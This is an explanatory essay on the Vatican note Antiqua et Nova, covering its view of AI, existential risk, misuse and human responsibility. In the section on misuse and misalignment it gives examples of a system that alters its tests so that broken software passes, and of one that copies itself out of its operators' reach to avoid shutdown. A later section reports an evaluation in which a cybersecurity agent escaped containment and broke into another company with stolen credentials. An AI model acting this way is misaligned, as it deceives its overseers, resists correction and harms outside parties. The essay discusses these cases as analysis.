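# Antiqua et Nova on AI risk, catastrophe and human responsibility

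## What is Antiqua et Nova, and what does it say AI is?

*Antiqua et Nova* is a note on artificial intelligence (AI) that two Vatican departments published on 28 January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis. In 117 paragraphs, it compares AI with human intelligence and considers what the comparison means for employment, medicine, schools, war and other subjects. One paragraph addresses the fear that AI could threaten the survival of humanity. The next calls what people with bad intentions might do with the technology the more pressing concern. Much of the writing on AI safety focuses instead on systems that stop doing what their builders intended. The difference is partly due to the kind of document the note is, and partly due to its view of what AI is.

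### Origin and readership

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican ministry that oversees Catholic teaching, wrote the note jointly with the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Their heads, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it, as Catholic News Service reported in *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. Francis had approved the text at an audience on 14 January and ordered its publication. It was issued on the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian on whom it relies for its account of the mind. The Latin title comes from the opening words, "With wisdom both ancient and new".

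Paragraph 5 addresses the note to people who hand on the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. The dicasteries also hope to reach anyone who thinks technology should serve the human person and the common good. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the note, points out that this is unusual for the doctrinal office, whose notes in recent decades have often corrected errors or restated contested points of faith and morals. It also finds the note's ethical principles strikingly close to those of secular bodies such as UNESCO, and traces the main lines of such texts back to the Asilomar AI Principles, a short list from a 2017 conference of AI researchers.

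Gerard O'Connell, who covers the Vatican for America Magazine, judged that *Antiqua et Nova* says little that is new and gathers existing teaching, above all Francis's own, into one place. Francis had devoted three major texts to AI in 2024 alone: a message for the World Day of Peace, another for the World Day of Social Communications, and an address to the G7 leaders in June. Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of the culture dicastery and one of the note's four signatories, told Vatican News that it is not the final word on AI. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales republished the interview as *Bishop Tighe*.

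### How much authority it has

The magisterium is the Catholic Church's teaching authority, which comes in degrees. *Donum Veritatis*, an instruction on the work of theologians (Vatican, 1990), states that a document of the Vatican's doctrinal office shares in the pope's "ordinary magisterium" when he expressly approves it. Ordinary magisterium is the everyday teaching that popes give without making an infallible definition. This rule applies to *Antiqua et Nova*, whose closing lines record Francis's approval.

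How Catholics should respond to such teaching depends on its content. For doctrine that the Church teaches without declaring it definitive, *Donum Veritatis* calls for a "religious submission of will and intellect", which has to be more than outward compliance. Church authorities also sometimes speak on questions still under discussion, where firm principles are mixed with "contingent and conjectural elements". The instruction allows that these documents may have deficiencies, and it asks a theologian with doubts to weigh the kind of document, how insistently the Church has repeated the teaching, and how the text expresses it.

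A note on AI is bound to contain both principles and judgments about circumstances. It is a principle that only persons are moral agents, beings who choose freely and can answer for their choices. The claim that one danger from a new technology is more pressing than another looks much more like a judgment about circumstances, which a Catholic could presumably revise as they change.

An encyclical, a letter in which the pope himself teaches, ranks higher than *Antiqua et Nova*. Both belong to the ordinary magisterium, but an encyclical carries "significant doctrinal weight", according to Catholic World Report's *EWTN News explains*. There is now an encyclical on the same subject, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and it came out ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's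 bulletin, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). A commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, describes the move from a document of two dicasteries to an encyclical as a leap in authority. That is fair, though the earlier document also had some authority.

Alexander Filipović calls the document a "doctrinal note" in *Antiqua et nova*, a commentary for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California. The document's own label is "Note", though the doctrinal office has used "Doctrinal Note" in the titles of other texts, such as one on evangelization in 2007. The label doesn't matter under the 1990 rule, which depends on the pope's approval.

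### The six parts, and where danger comes in

Part I is a short introduction. Part II (paragraphs 7 to 12) discusses what AI is, and Part III (13 to 35) describes how philosophers and theologians have understood human intelligence. Part IV (36 to 48) covers ethics and responsibility in general terms. Part V (49 to 107) takes up half the document and applies the earlier reasoning to ten areas of life: society, human relationships, the economy and labour, healthcare, education, misinformation, privacy, the environment, warfare, and the relationship with God. Part VI concludes with reflections on wisdom.

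The Vatican departments gave danger no part of its own. The passages that bear most on it are scattered:

| Paragraphs | Place in the note | Danger under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Part II, what AI is | Highly advanced AI that could "eclipse the human person" |
| 44–46 | Part IV, ethics | Unclear responsibility when an opaque system goes wrong; weaker control over systems that learn independently |
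| 53–54 | Part V, society | The power of a few companies; the "technocratic paradigm", Francis's name for the outlook that treats all problems as solvable by technology alone |
| 98–103 | Part V, warfare | Autonomous weapons, an arms race, "existential risk", malicious use |
| 104–106 | Part V, God | People who cede control of resources to machines, or who make AI a substitute for God |
| 108–111 | Part VI, conclusions | Responsibility that fails to grow along with human power; people who shift it onto machines |

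Antiqua et Nova discusses the survival of humanity in only one passage, which is in the section on warfare, far from the paragraph that introduces superhuman AI.

### Intelligence as a function, and intelligence as part of a person

Antiqua et Nova begins its account of AI with a definition from John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who organized the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a research programme. McCarthy described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 also concerns behaviour, and counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. In paragraph 11, Antiqua et Nova objects that "behavior" here means only the performance of specific intellectual tasks. This leaves out emotion, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility, as well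 as how the machine arrived at its answer.

Antiqua et Nova describes AI's intelligence as "functional", meaning that people judge a system by whether it produces appropriate responses. They often do so on the presumption that the mind's activities break down into digitized steps that a machine can replicate. Human intelligence, according to paragraph 10, "is a faculty that pertains to the person in his or her entirety". The dicasteries think that using the word "intelligence" for both is misleading.

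Part III explains what "entirety" includes. Aquinas distinguished two modes of a single intelligence: *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. In the tradition the note follows, being rational also includes willing, loving, choosing and desiring, along with the bodily functions connected to them. On this view, spirit and matter form one nature in a human being, and the spirit needs the body to know things in its normal way. Understanding therefore grows out of sensation, feeling, relationships with other people and a person's own history.

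AI has no such life to draw on. It learns from large datasets, which include records of human experience, and Antiqua et Nova treats this training as fundamentally different from the way a person develops (paragraph 31). As examples of what AI lacks, the document says that a person can learn a great deal from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation, or a sunset (paragraph 33). It therefore concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think" (paragraph 12). A footnote adds that anyone who does speak of machines thinking should make clear that the word then refers to calculation.

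The dicasteries have a moral reason for insisting on the distinction. They argue in paragraph 34 that if intelligence is only the capacity to get tasks done, it becomes easy to value people by the work they can perform, which makes an unborn child, an unconscious patient or a suffering old person seem to be worth less. They hold that human dignity comes from being created in the image of God and so does not vary with ability.

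*Antiqua et Nova* also says that AI should be seen as "a product" of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (paragraph 35), and calls it "a tool, not a person" (paragraph 59). *AI and the Vatican* explains the second description by comparing AI to a high-speed train, which moves people far faster than they can travel on foot, though somebody must still decide which cities it should connect. On this view, people choose the ends and AI supplies the means, including means that nobody had thought of.

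Antiqua et Nova makes some claims about today's AI systems and others about any possible system, with little to mark the shift between them. Paragraph 32 states that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open that a later system might. Footnote 10 concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do any task within the scope of human intelligence, and states that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". No engineering advance could refute this, because the footnote already grants the appearance of intelligence. Philosophers who think a mind is just a set of functions will object that the footnote assumes what is in dispute. The dicasteries' argument depends on the account of the person in Part III, and a reader who rejects that account will probably reject the footnote too.

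The account puts very little limit on what AI might do. Paragraph 3 acknowledges that AI often rivals or surpasses human speed and skill in producing text and images, that its designers intend it to make certain choices autonomously, and that it can find solutions its programmers did not foresee. Paragraph 33 calls its capacities "seemingly limitless", but denies that they compare with the human grasp of reality. So a system could be purely functional, in the note's sense, and still outperform people at most of what they do.

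### AGI and superintelligence in paragraph 9

Paragraph 8 describes existing systems as "narrow AI", which developers typically design for limited functions such as translating languages, predicting the path of a storm or answering questions. That description already fit only loosely in January 2025, when a single chatbot could do several of these tasks. According to paragraph 9, many researchers aspire to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some argue that AGI could one day reach "superintelligence", surpassing human intellectual capacities, or help bring about "super-longevity" through advances in biotechnology. Some people look forward to such changes, which the note treats as hypothetical. Others are afraid that AI would then "eclipse the human person".

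The Vatican departments are reporting opinions here, and they do not estimate how likely any of this is or when it might happen. They also do not explain "eclipse", which could mean that machines outshine people, replace them or destroy them. The paragraph's footnote suggests a worry about human identity. It discusses transhumanists, who want technology to carry people past their biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect it to change people so much that they may no longer count as human. It criticizes both for treating the body as an obstacle and does not mention AI systems that act against their makers.

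Paragraph 104 describes AGI as a hypothetical AI that would "match or surpass" human intelligence, which blurs the distinction paragraph 9 drew between AGI and superintelligence. The earlier wording is more useful because it distinguishes a machine that can do what people do from one that can do more.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Writers on AI safety distinguish several ways AI could do harm. One is misuse, when people deliberately use AI for bad ends. If a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money, the system has done what its user wanted.

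Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its makers did not intend. Suppose a company trains a system to repair software and rewards it whenever the software passes a set of tests. The system might learn to alter the tests instead of repairing the software, even if nobody at the company had bad intentions.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers beyond its operators' reach and keep running after they try to shut it down. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control. The company with the doctored tests can still notice the trick, switch the system off and retrain it.

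Antiqua et Nova uses only one of these terms, misuse, in paragraph 87 on deepfakes and paragraph 102 on malicious intentions. It comes closest to the other two in paragraph 45, where the dicasteries write that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", even when nobody can reconstruct the paths they follow. But they concede that people's ability to control these systems "may effectively diminish" as models become more capable of independent learning. The paragraph ends with the "critical question" of how to make sure that such systems work for people and not against them.

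## What does the note say about existential risk from AI?

Antiqua et Nova discusses the survival of humanity in only one passage. It appears in the paragraphs on war (98 to 103), following a discussion of drones and autonomous weapons.

### Remote warfare and autonomous weapons

In paragraph 98, the Holy See's note follows Augustine, who called peace "the tranquility of order", and describes it as more than the absence of war or a balance of power between enemies. Peace must come from justice, diplomacy and respect for people, and the tools used to keep it can never justify injustice or oppression.

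Antiqua et Nova accepts in paragraph 99 that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace and protect themselves. It then repeats Pope Francis's worry that soldiers who operate weapons from a distance perceive less of the devastation and feel less responsible for it. Autonomous weapons are a further problem because they make war easier to wage, while Catholic teaching allows war only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence. A government that risks none of its own soldiers has less reason to exhaust the alternatives. The note also warns of an arms race, with weapons spreading well beyond what people can oversee.

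In paragraph 100, Antiqua et Nova objects to lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment. It quotes Francis, who asked the G7 leaders in June 2024 to reconsider developing these weapons and to prohibit their use: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." In a statement to the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2024, cited in a footnote, the Holy See said that such weapons can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with the laws of war.

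This objection applies however well the weapons work. Suppose an autonomous drone killed fewer civilians by mistake than a human pilot would. The dicasteries would presumably still want to ban it, because no human would have judged that the particular person it killed should die. Supporters of the drone could reply that the civilians it spared would disagree. The note's only answer to that is its view that persons alone are moral agents.

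### The "small step" to catastrophe

Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 101 that it is "a small step" from machines that kill autonomously and precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, it says, some AI researchers worry that the technology poses an "existential risk", since it could act in ways that threaten the survival of entire regions or of humanity itself. The note says this danger "demands serious attention".

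They offer no support for the small step, and it isn't obvious how small it is. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on whether military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, concentrate on two scenarios: swarms of autonomous weapons, and AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems. The chapter outlines six ways the second could add to the danger.

Paragraph 101 is more naturally read as describing a swarm. Once software can pick out and kill one person, copying it costs almost nothing. But the drones still cost money, and somebody has to manufacture, transport and launch them, so Maas and colleagues examine the barriers and disincentives to using swarms this way. Even a swarm that killed a million people would leave humanity very far from extinct. The nuclear route needs no such build-up, because the weapons already exist and AI would only have to make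 their use more likely. But that route doesn't involve a step from precise killing to mass killing, since a system that had never fired a weapon could help start a nuclear war by giving a false warning of an attack.

The dicasteries do not name the researchers or cite anything they wrote, so a bishop who wanted to know why anyone believes that AI could end humanity would have no source to consult. Both footnotes to the paragraph refer to Church teaching on war. The omission is odd in a document whose 215 footnotes include references to John McCarthy, Alan Turing, UNESCO and a United Nations advisory body on AI.

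The note, which Francis approved, uses the phrase "existential risk" to report what researchers fear, though some press reports credited the phrase to him. The dicasteries themselves judge that the danger demands serious attention. They also apply the term to the destruction of an entire region, while most writers on existential risk reserve it for events that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

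In the rest of the paragraph, *Antiqua et Nova* compares AI with older weapons. Quoting Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, it recalls the Church's long-standing concern about technologies that give war "an uncontrollable destructive power" over innocent civilians. It then repeats the call for an entirely new attitude to war in *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 document on the Church in the modern world. The comparison has some advantages, since Catholics have been thinking about nuclear weapons for eighty years and already accept that a human invention could kill everyone.

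It also narrows the subject to weapons. A warhead has no aims and does nothing until someone launches it, so the remedies are treaties, disarmament and careful control over who can launch it. An AI system that caused a catastrophe against its makers' wishes might have no connection to any army, and a weapons treaty would not cover it. The phrase about technology that could "act" in dangerous ways leaves room for such a case, but the dicasteries do not develop it or connect it with their admission in paragraph 45 that human control over AI may diminish.

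### Why misuse comes first

In paragraph 102, the dicasteries write that although the "theoretical risks of AI deserve attention", the "more immediate and pressing concern" is how individuals with malicious intentions might misuse it. They reason that AI, like any tool, extends human power. They say nobody can predict its future capabilities, but people's past actions "provide clear warnings", and the atrocities of history are enough to cause deep concern. A footnote quotes Francis on sophisticated weapons that end up "in the wrong hands" and make terrorist attacks easier.

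The atrocities that Antiqua et Nova cites are good evidence that people will abuse AI. But they don't show how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster that nobody intended, so they can't establish which danger is greater. The comparison is even harder if AI's capabilities are as unpredictable as the note says, because what people did with weaker tools is then a poorer guide to the future.

Calling a danger "theoretical" also does little to settle how seriously to take it. A full-scale nuclear war is theoretical too, in the sense that it has never happened, but popes have spent decades pleading for disarmament. The dicasteries give no probabilities or dates for either danger. They rank the two by immediacy, which can give a very different result from ranking them by expected harm, the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability.

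Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that terrorists will use AI to kill 100,000 people within five years. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will lose control of an AI system in twenty years and that it will kill all eight billion of them. The terrorist attack is more urgent because it is much closer and much more likely. But its expected toll is 90,000 deaths, while the expected toll of the loss of control is eight million, about 89 times as many. The attack would have the higher expected toll only if the chance of losing control were below roughly 1 in 89,000.

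These figures are hypothetical. Besides expected deaths, it also matters how much people can do about each danger and when they have to begin. If preventing the later disaster took fifteen years of research, the work would be urgent now, even though the disaster was not immediate.

Misuse and extinction risk also overlap. A terrorist group that used AI to design a pandemic would be misusing it, and might also threaten humanity's survival. If autonomous weapons, which paragraph 101 discusses first, caused a massacre, it would most likely be because someone ordered it. So paragraph 102 ranks what malicious people might do with AI above other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than strictly ranking misuse above extinction.

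### The case for the note's order

There are still good reasons for the dicasteries' choice. People already use AI for fraud and deepfakes, and a bishop or a legislator can find the victims and ask what would have helped them. Nobody has comparable evidence about the end of humanity. A policy that always follows expected harm also lets whoever describes the largest disaster set the priorities, because a tiny probability multiplied by billions of deaths will outweigh almost any ordinary evil. Since nobody can measure that probability, the conclusion depends heavily on a guess.

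A church has no special skill at forecasting technology, and it is reasonable for it to speak most firmly about what it knows best, including human wickedness. But Aquinas counted foresight as part of prudence, which in the Catholic tradition is the virtue of judging well what to do in particular circumstances. A prudent person thinks about future dangers, especially those that would be impossible to undo.

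The best argument for the note's approach is that many duties don't depend on forecasts. If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, it is wrong whether AGI arrives in two years or never. An officer who refuses to deploy such a machine doesn't need to estimate the probability of extinction. The same refusal keeps the weapon from terrorists and from any system that might later malfunction.

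Paragraph 103 sets out a duty of this kind. It begins with John Paul II's warning that humanity can turn the world into a garden or a pile of rubble. To keep humanity from "spiraling into self-destruction", the dicasteries want "a clear stand" against every application that would "inherently threaten" people's lives or dignity. Lethal autonomous weapons presumably qualify, given paragraph 100. A general-purpose AI system does not seem to be inherently threatening, since it has many harmless uses. The dicasteries list no other examples. For military AI in general, they ask for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny", which is weaker than a ban.

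However, duties against malice and against inherently lethal technology would not cover every danger. A company that trained an unsafe system with good intentions would violate neither. Explaining what the company did wrong would require a duty not to gamble with other people's lives, and applying that duty requires some idea of how likely harm is. The note's order therefore works better as advice about where to start than as a judgment about which danger is worse.

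### AGI in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a study by the Vatican's International Theological Commission of how Christians should understand the human person as technology changes, returns to the question of control. The commission approved it unanimously in 2025, and it appeared the following March with Leo XIV's approval. According to Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, the commission is formally an advisory body and the pope may reject its guidance, but its publications tend to reliably indicate what a pope will say next.

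Antiqua et Nova describes AGI as a future technology that would depend on quantum processors and could replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence". The quantum requirement is strange, since AI companies are pursuing AGI on conventional chips. In paragraph 38, the note warns that if people consciously weaken or abandon parts of their own intelligence, AGI could have profound consequences "that risk escaping human control". It also reports that some people expect humanity to ask AI to manage the problems AI has created, in a cycle that would become irreversible.

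This scenario is closer to the AI safety literature than anything in paragraph 101, because it does not require a weapon or a malicious actor. But Antiqua et Nova describes the consequences of the technology escaping control, not a system that resists correction. The scenario begins with people giving up their own abilities, so it is mainly a warning about dependence.

The International Theological Commission also discusses an "intense race" to get from self-improving AI systems to AGI, which some pursue without enough caution. In paragraph 41, it calls the goal "still far off", but in the next sentence it leaves open whether AGI is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation".

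### The encyclical's silence

*Magnifica Humanitas* followed in May. In its introduction, Leo XIV contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel wanted to reach heaven by their own power and ended up scattered. Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section to repair. Leo asks his readers to follow Nehemiah's example with AI and to avoid both "naïve enthusiasms" and "unfounded fears" (paragraph 14), though he doesn't say which fears are unfounded.

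*What the Pope got wrong* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, criticises Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* for never discussing AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. It compares the encyclical unfavourably with *Antiqua et Nova*, which discussed both. It also quotes Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Vatican on AI, who had written in Transformer that superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight". Benanti was speaking for himself and called for oversight rather than a ban. But he named superintelligence and called for limits on developing it, which *Magnifica Humanitas* does not do.

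The encyclical's chapters on technology and war support the complaint. In paragraph 194, Leo uses "capable of destroying all of humanity" to describe nuclear weapons. His passage on AI weapons cites paragraphs 99 and 103 of the note but not 101 or 102, which cover existential risk and the ranking of misuse. He goes further than the dicasteries did on autonomous weapons. In paragraph 198 he rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, a rule that could also apply well outside war.

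Leo's encyclical also puts a different danger first. "The risk extends beyond the misuse of certain technologies", he writes in paragraph 112. He considers the technocratic paradigm a graver threat than misuse because it could make an "anti-human vision" seem normal, which is a different concern from extinction.

Transformer's contrast is fair, but it slightly overstates the older document's attention to existential risk. *Antiqua et Nova* gave the destruction of humanity one paragraph, ranked it below misuse in the next, and discussed AGI elsewhere without connecting it to that risk. Leo did not retract any of this. In paragraph 97 he declines to give a comprehensive treatment of AI because authoritative ones already exist, and a footnote lists the note and *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* among them. He even borrows the theologians' sentence about human greatness and limitation, but he does not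 use their warning about AGI.

### "Fake news"

Four months later, on 28 September 2026, Leo addressed the subject directly when reporters asked him about AI on his flight home from France. He said the concerns of many experts "should be taken seriously" and added, "I don't think that that is fake news, as some have said", according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026).

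Leo then urged dialogue and research so that AI never reaches "a point where it could destroy humanity". He described AI itself as the possible destroyer and did not mention malicious people or weapons. In the reported remarks, he did not call the danger theoretical or rank it below misuse. The remarks are consistent with what he wrote in May about unfounded fears if he thinks the experts' fears have some foundation. But an answer to reporters has much less authority than an encyclical or a note that a pope has formally approved.

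The remark was obviously aimed at Donald Trump, who had told the UN General Assembly the week before that fears about AI's dangers to humanity were a "hoax". Reuters called the pope's words an apparent rebuke. Leo also criticized Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had told CBS News that month that he agreed with Trump. Leo had read that Huang now saw a way to build guardrails into certain AI models, but he was sceptical and said Huang was the same man who wanted no limits and no government regulation. The Straits Times reported that Trump was due to meet Huang and other technology executives at the White House the next day.

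Still, The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026) reported that the prospect of AI destroying humanity does not keep the pope up at night. He also told reporters that he was not in "panic mode", according to The News International's *Pope Leo doubles down on AI warnings after return from France* (2026).

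## Why does the note place responsibility on people and on concentrated power?

*Antiqua et Nova* has a philosophical reason for putting misuse first and tracing the danger of AI back to people.

### Why a person has to answer

*Antiqua et Nova* states in paragraph 39 that, between a machine and a human being, only the human "is truly a moral agent". A footnote cites the Catholic Catechism, which calls a person who acts deliberately "the father of his acts". Pope Francis similarly told the G7 leaders that a machine can make a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, but only a human being can decide, because deciding takes practical wisdom (*Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, 2024).

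The dicasteries also say in paragraph 39 that people design AI systems and determine what they are for, so human choices lie behind whatever an AI system does. Their argument needs this premise because the fact that AI isn't a moral agent doesn't by itself mean that somebody must be responsible whenever it does harm. A river isn't a moral agent either, and when it floods a village there may be nobody to blame, because human choices don't lie behind everything a river does.

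Antiqua et Nova calls for accountability "at each stage of the decision-making process" and places ultimate responsibility on the human decision-makers (paragraph 44). The duty falls on those who develop, produce, manage and oversee AI systems, and also on those who use them (paragraph 46). A user who follows a system's results is still responsible for the power she has delegated to it.

In paragraph 111, Antiqua et Nova quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who noticed that people like to blame machines for personal and social problems. He thought this humiliating and wrote that "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine." A bank manager who tells a customer that the computer refused her loan may be describing the procedure accurately. But he is also implying that he had no choice, which Berdyaev would consider beneath the manager's dignity.

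### A hospital that ranks its patients

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) discusses an American algorithm that ranked patients for limited places in a programme for people with chronic illnesses. It is representative of tools that affect roughly 200 million people a year. Its designers used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed. But people can have low costs because they are healthy or because they have trouble getting treatment, and the algorithm put Black patients at a disadvantage compared with white patients who were less sick. Hilbert blames the decision to use costs as a measure of need and finds no malice.

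The dicasteries don't work through a case like this, but their principles divide the responsibility fairly clearly. The developers are responsible for choosing cost as the target and for not checking whether it was misleading. The hospital's managers are responsible for buying the software, deciding what a high rank entitles a patient to, and whether doctors have enough time to disagree with the ranking. Regulators and auditors are responsible for checking who gets the places. The doctor is responsible for what happens to her patient, because paragraph 74 states that treatment decisions "must always remain with the human person".

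Paragraph 75 goes further and rejects using AI to determine who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency", so a tool that ranks patients by cost looks suspect even if a doctor approves every decision. The dicasteries also repeat Francis's warning that errors in such systems multiply. A prejudiced ranking tool can harm patients at every hospital that buys it, not just the patients of a single doctor.

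Still, the doctor comes last in the chain and probably knows the least about the software. If she has two minutes per patient and no idea why a woman was ranked 1,400th, giving her "ultimate responsibility" could just mean she takes the blame for everyone else. The demand for accountability at each stage is supposed to prevent this, but the dicasteries don't explain how to weigh each person's share.

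### Matthias and the responsibility gap

All of this assumes that somebody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, there may be no such person.

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, started from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. This view works well for most products. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A product's instructions, even unwritten ones, mark where control passes from the maker to the user.

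A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, costing a lot of money. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. Some mistakes are also unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error, however well its engineers did their jobs. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

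Matthias's medical example poses a problem for paragraph 74. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its builders made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. In a footnote, Matthias rejected the idea that an expert should check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. The dicasteries themselves hope, in paragraph 72, that AI will bring good care to isolated people. A village nurse could make the final decision about treatment, as paragraph 74 requires, but if she can't judge the program's reading of the biopsy, her control over that decision is mostly nominal.

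### How far paragraph 44 answers him

The dicasteries recognise part of the problem in paragraph 44, where they write that deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached its solution, that results may become evident only in the medium or long term, and that "determining who is responsible becomes difficult". This wording suggests that someone is responsible but hard to identify, whereas Matthias argued that there might be nobody responsible. Francis came closer to conceding this at the G7, where he said that the good use of advanced AI would not be fully under the control of its users or its programmers. The footnote to paragraph 44 cites the same address but quotes a different passage, about leaving decisions to people.

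How much of the gap remains depends on what "responsibility" means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished four gaps. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, lists them as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In order, they roughly concern whether anyone deserves blame, whether anyone can explain to the people affected what happened and why, whether institutions answer to the public, and whether the people involved take care beforehand.

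The dicasteries do best on the last two. They want the law to hold every legal entity accountable (paragraph 46), and they describe responsibility as care for others, "more than simply accounting for results achieved" (paragraph 47). They also call for transparent algorithms, which would help with explanations if engineers knew how to build them. They have much less to offer on culpability. A hospital can appoint someone in advance to answer for its software, much as a captain answers for a ship. That gives victims somebody to complain to and the appointee a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that she deserves blame for something she could not have foreseen.

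Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, offers a more recent reply, aimed mainly at the law. A person has to specify an objective for any machine-learning system before it can learn. Other people then choose its training data, deploy it, give it instructions, and monitor it or fail to. Hilbert would trace a harm back through these five layers and divide liability according to how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the result was.

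One of Hilbert's cases involves human responsibility, even though it looks at first like a clear example of the gap. During an evaluation, a cybersecurity agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company. It took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, all in an attempt to get a higher score. No human chose that break-in, but the people running the evaluation can answer for deliberately disabling the safety classifiers to measure the agent's raw capability.

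This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the makers of a learning system bear no blame at all. It is less effective against Matthias, who already allowed that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but treated this as separate from fault for what a lift then did. Hilbert accepts that unforeseeability reduces culpability. He also admits that the law still struggles to divide liability among many contributors, prove fault when a model is opaque, deal with harms that appear only after release, and keep its remedies current with the technology. The dicasteries had already raised two of these difficulties, opacity and late-emerging harm.

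*The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus among philosophers on any proposed solution to the moral gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between fatalists, who think nobody can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it, with constructive proposals in between. The dicasteries belong somewhere in the middle, since they see a real difficulty but think people can organise themselves to deal with it.

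Responsibility would be harder still to assign for an AI system with no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps running after its owner is gone. It would then have none of the "human decision-makers" that paragraph 44 refers to, unless that term includes whoever let it run unattended.

### Power in a few hands

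If responsibility depends on control, those with the most control bear the most responsibility. The dicasteries make this point in paragraph 108, quoting the Second Vatican Council on how responsibility broadens as human power grows. In paragraph 53, they object that a few powerful companies control the mainstream applications of AI. No individual can fully oversee the enormous datasets, and the dicasteries fear that this lack of clear accountability will let companies manipulate AI for their own gain or to steer public opinion. They also warn in paragraph 64 that large AI companies might keep all the value the technology creates, leaving nothing for the businesses that use it.

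ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, or about one person in nine on Earth, according to figures Hilbert cites. This is the product's reach, not OpenAI's market share, but it means that one company's decisions can affect a large part of the world's population. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is 630,000 people, and the company largely determines how the chatbot responds to them.

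Francis was already worried about concentrated power in *Laudato si* (2015), his encyclical on the environment. He recalled the atomic bombs and the technology that totalitarian regimes used to kill millions of people. He asked who would end up with all this power, and called it "extremely risky for a small part of humanity to have it" (paragraph 104).

At the G7, Pope Francis described technology as "an arrangement of power" that enables some people to do certain things and prevents others from doing different ones. He may have meant something like the example he gives elsewhere in the address, of judges who use software to help decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software may draw on the prisoner's ethnic origin, or on a minor offence from years ago such as an unpaid parking fine, and it can't take into account that people change. It gives the court a quick prediction,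 in the form of a score that may decide the prisoner's future.

In the same address, Francis called AI "above all else a tool" whose benefits and harms depend on its use. This and his claim that no innovation is neutral can both be true if designers determine some of the tool's effects before anyone uses it. For example, a fair-minded judge who relies on AI software will still pass on any prejudices in its data.

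In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV extends the point about power by asking who chooses the values that AI is aligned to. Even if an AI does what its makers intend, their intentions may not be good. Companies commonly train chatbots by having people judge which answers are better, then rewarding the model for similar answers. Whoever writes the judges' instructions therefore helps decide how the chatbot talks with hundreds of millions of people about religion, strikes or suicide.

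*Antiqua et Nova* had already observed in paragraph 41 that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. Leo's question is harder because these groups disagree and someone's view has to prevail. It arises even when a company doesn't want to manipulate anyone. Rules against misuse wouldn't settle it, since a chatbot that promotes its maker's values may be working as intended.

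### The technocratic paradigm

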